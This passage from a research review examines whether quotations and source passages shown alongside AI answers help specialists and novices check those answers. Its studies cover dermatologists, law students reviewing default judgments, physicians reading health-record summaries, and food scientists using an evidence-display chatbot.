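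If the third reviewer's decision served as the reference label, as the design suggests, the label was not fully independent of RobotReviewer, because one of the two assessments behind every decision came from someone who had seen RobotReviewer's suggestions. If a wrong suggestion persuaded that person and then the third reviewer, the trial would have counted the mistake as correct. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* notes that reviewers often disagree about risk of bias without any AI, so even a careful reference label is uncertain.

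In both experiments, RobotReviewer supplied a rating and a quotation together, so neither experiment can show whether the rating or the quotation saved time or changed a judgment. Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its explanation and verdicts with the quotations, but not when they saw quotations alone, which suggests that the difference matters. If RobotReviewer highlighted the text and left the rating blank, raters might save less time but catch more errors.

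### Dermatologists and quoted guidelines

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After first answering a question, they saw an AI system's answer and passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The system used Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

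The model highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without being told which answer the passage was meant to support. This should have kept the highlights from favouring the AI's answer, although the AI had selected the passages.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| | Physicians' first answer right | Final answer right |
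|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |
| All 736 decisions | 71% | 83% |

When the AI was wrong, physicians over-relied on it. Seeing its answer and passages lowered their accuracy by 18 points, because they abandoned 17 of their 48 initially correct answers and corrected none of their 44 wrong ones. The AI was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. In Si and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers shown written explanations were about as accurate as the physicians, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but these physicians' training clearly did not prevent over-reliance.

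Whether these raters kept or changed their answers depended heavily on whether they thought a passage supported the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 93 of 121 cases if they judged at least one passage supportive, and in 17 of 50 if they judged none supportive. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases if they judged a passage supportive, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

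These figures do not prove that the passages changed the physicians' minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and someone already persuaded by the answer may be more willing to say that a passage supports it. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the passages or include a group that saw the answer alone. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from a second look at the question. The sample was small, and physicians kept 8 of 23 right answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 53%.

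Making people read the sources is not enough to prevent the harm. Most people in the experiments on links never opened one, but these physicians had to judge every passage and still accepted many wrong answers. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

However, the physicians could not use what they knew about particular sources, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge only the text. A specialist may know that one guideline is out of date or that another is the accepted authority. Warren and colleagues also hid the names of their sources, but their non-expert participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. Showing the names might help specialists more than novices, but neither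 study tested this.

Accuracy rose at every level of experience, but this is weak evidence about beginners. Only five of the 46 raters were still in residency or had finished it less than a year earlier, and there was no group without medical training.

### Court files and hospital records

Evidence may help specialists most when they would otherwise have to search for it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the creditor asks the court for a judgment because the debtor has not responded. Court staff must check that the creditor's documents meet certain legal requirements, such as proof of who now owns the debt. A case file averages about 55 pages. The team's AI tool gave a recommendation on whether each requirement was met and cited short quotations or tables, which it highlighted in the original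 documents.

In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that needed a long search through the file, where they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. Irons and colleagues' extracts also worked about as well as a whole article for tasks like finding an address or a payment date, but not for checking a summary.

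However, average accuracy can hide what happens to errors. In the 188 real cases the team examined, every file met two of the seven requirements, so a reviewer who approved those two without looking would always have been right about them. The students also had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case in Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues therefore regard the test as conservative. But an attorney with four minutes might accept a recommendation without opening the quotation, which could make the gain in accuracy smaller.

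The students saw recommendations and quotations together, so this experiment can't separate their effects either. Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlights cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Physicians had less success with summaries of patient records. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. They always had the full record, and for half of the cases they were also assigned an AI summary with references to the original notes. With the summary, they took 9.5 minutes per patient and were 86.7% accurate, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88.1%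 without it. Neither difference was significant.

When physicians had the summary, they used only the summary for 69.5% of the questions, even though the notes it cited were available. They said they valued the references, but these were at the bottom of the page, and some physicians asked to be able to see each source by hovering over the text. The summary's effect on speed varied significantly among physicians. Those who used it more also finished faster, though this may be because they found it easier to use or had easier cases.

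Research on other legal tools supplies little of the missing evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different things, including invented facts, errors in commercial research tools and professors' preferences. For fact-checking, Warren and colleagues recruited only non-experts, so their results can't show whether professionals would use the same evidence differently.

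### When subject knowledge prompts a check

Interviews and observation give some idea of how specialists use their knowledge. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) first watched two food-science students and three computer-science students use a chatbot that answered questions about food and disease. Tables beside each answer listed the facts the chatbot had retrieved from a database built from scientific papers. The researchers had planted errors, for example by reversing the meaning of positive and negative correlations.

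People in both groups read the answer first and checked little of the evidence. A food scientist skipped checking when an answer matched expectations, and a computer scientist accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Knowing the subject can therefore lead people to check less, because a familiar answer seems to need less checking. The study had five participants and didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the food scientists missed fewer errors.

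The researchers then built VArify, which shows a summary of the evidence before the answer and lets users open the sentence behind each fact. Six food-science researchers used it in a second study, which had no planted errors. One of them doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow substance in turmeric, and opened the source. It described an experiment in which scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries, and the database had wrongly recorded the curcumin as an ingredient of the fruit.

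The quotation exposed the error, but the researcher looked at it only because the claim seemed unlikely. A novice might have had no reason to look. Two participants also noticed that the system listed surprisingly few foods connected with heart disease, and one traced the problem to a search for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. A specialist may notice such an omission, which a quotation can't reveal. Lee and colleagues point out that if the system hasn't retrieved a fact and the user doesn't know about it, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

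The second study had no novices and used a different display, so it can't be compared directly with the first. Neither study measured accuracy or speed.

### Knowledge, checking skill and familiarity

None of these studies randomly assigned both specialists and novices to rate the same claims with or without quotations under the same rules. The table lists the differences between people that readers can examine in each study.

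| Study | What differed between people | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Boyd-Graber | Subject knowledge, quiz skill and familiarity with similar games | All differed together, and the groups played under different rules |
| Soboczenski and colleagues | Experience of systematic reviews | No results by experience |
| Arno and colleagues | Nothing tested; all were new to RobotReviewer | No results by experience in the published summary |
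| Chanda and colleagues | Years of medical practice | Few beginners and nobody outside medicine |
| Worledge and colleagues | Nothing tested; all were law students | No practising court staff |
| Verma and colleagues | Medical specialty, and practice during the session | Only eight people |
| Lee and colleagues | Field of study, in the first study only | Five people, and no measure of accuracy |

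Practice with a task can affect speed more than the help being tested. In the study by Verma and colleagues, physicians took an average of 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last, a drop of 3.9 minutes, whereas the summary saved less than one. The physicians were learning the questions, the record system and the summary at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from getting used to the AI tool.

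Skill at checking can also improve without specialist knowledge. In a later round, Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers were more accurate unaided than before, and quotations no longer gave them a significant benefit. Experienced checkers may already know how to find the right passage, in which case they would gain more from background information about the subject. Quotations may still save search time for subject specialists, who may know when a passage is missing something.
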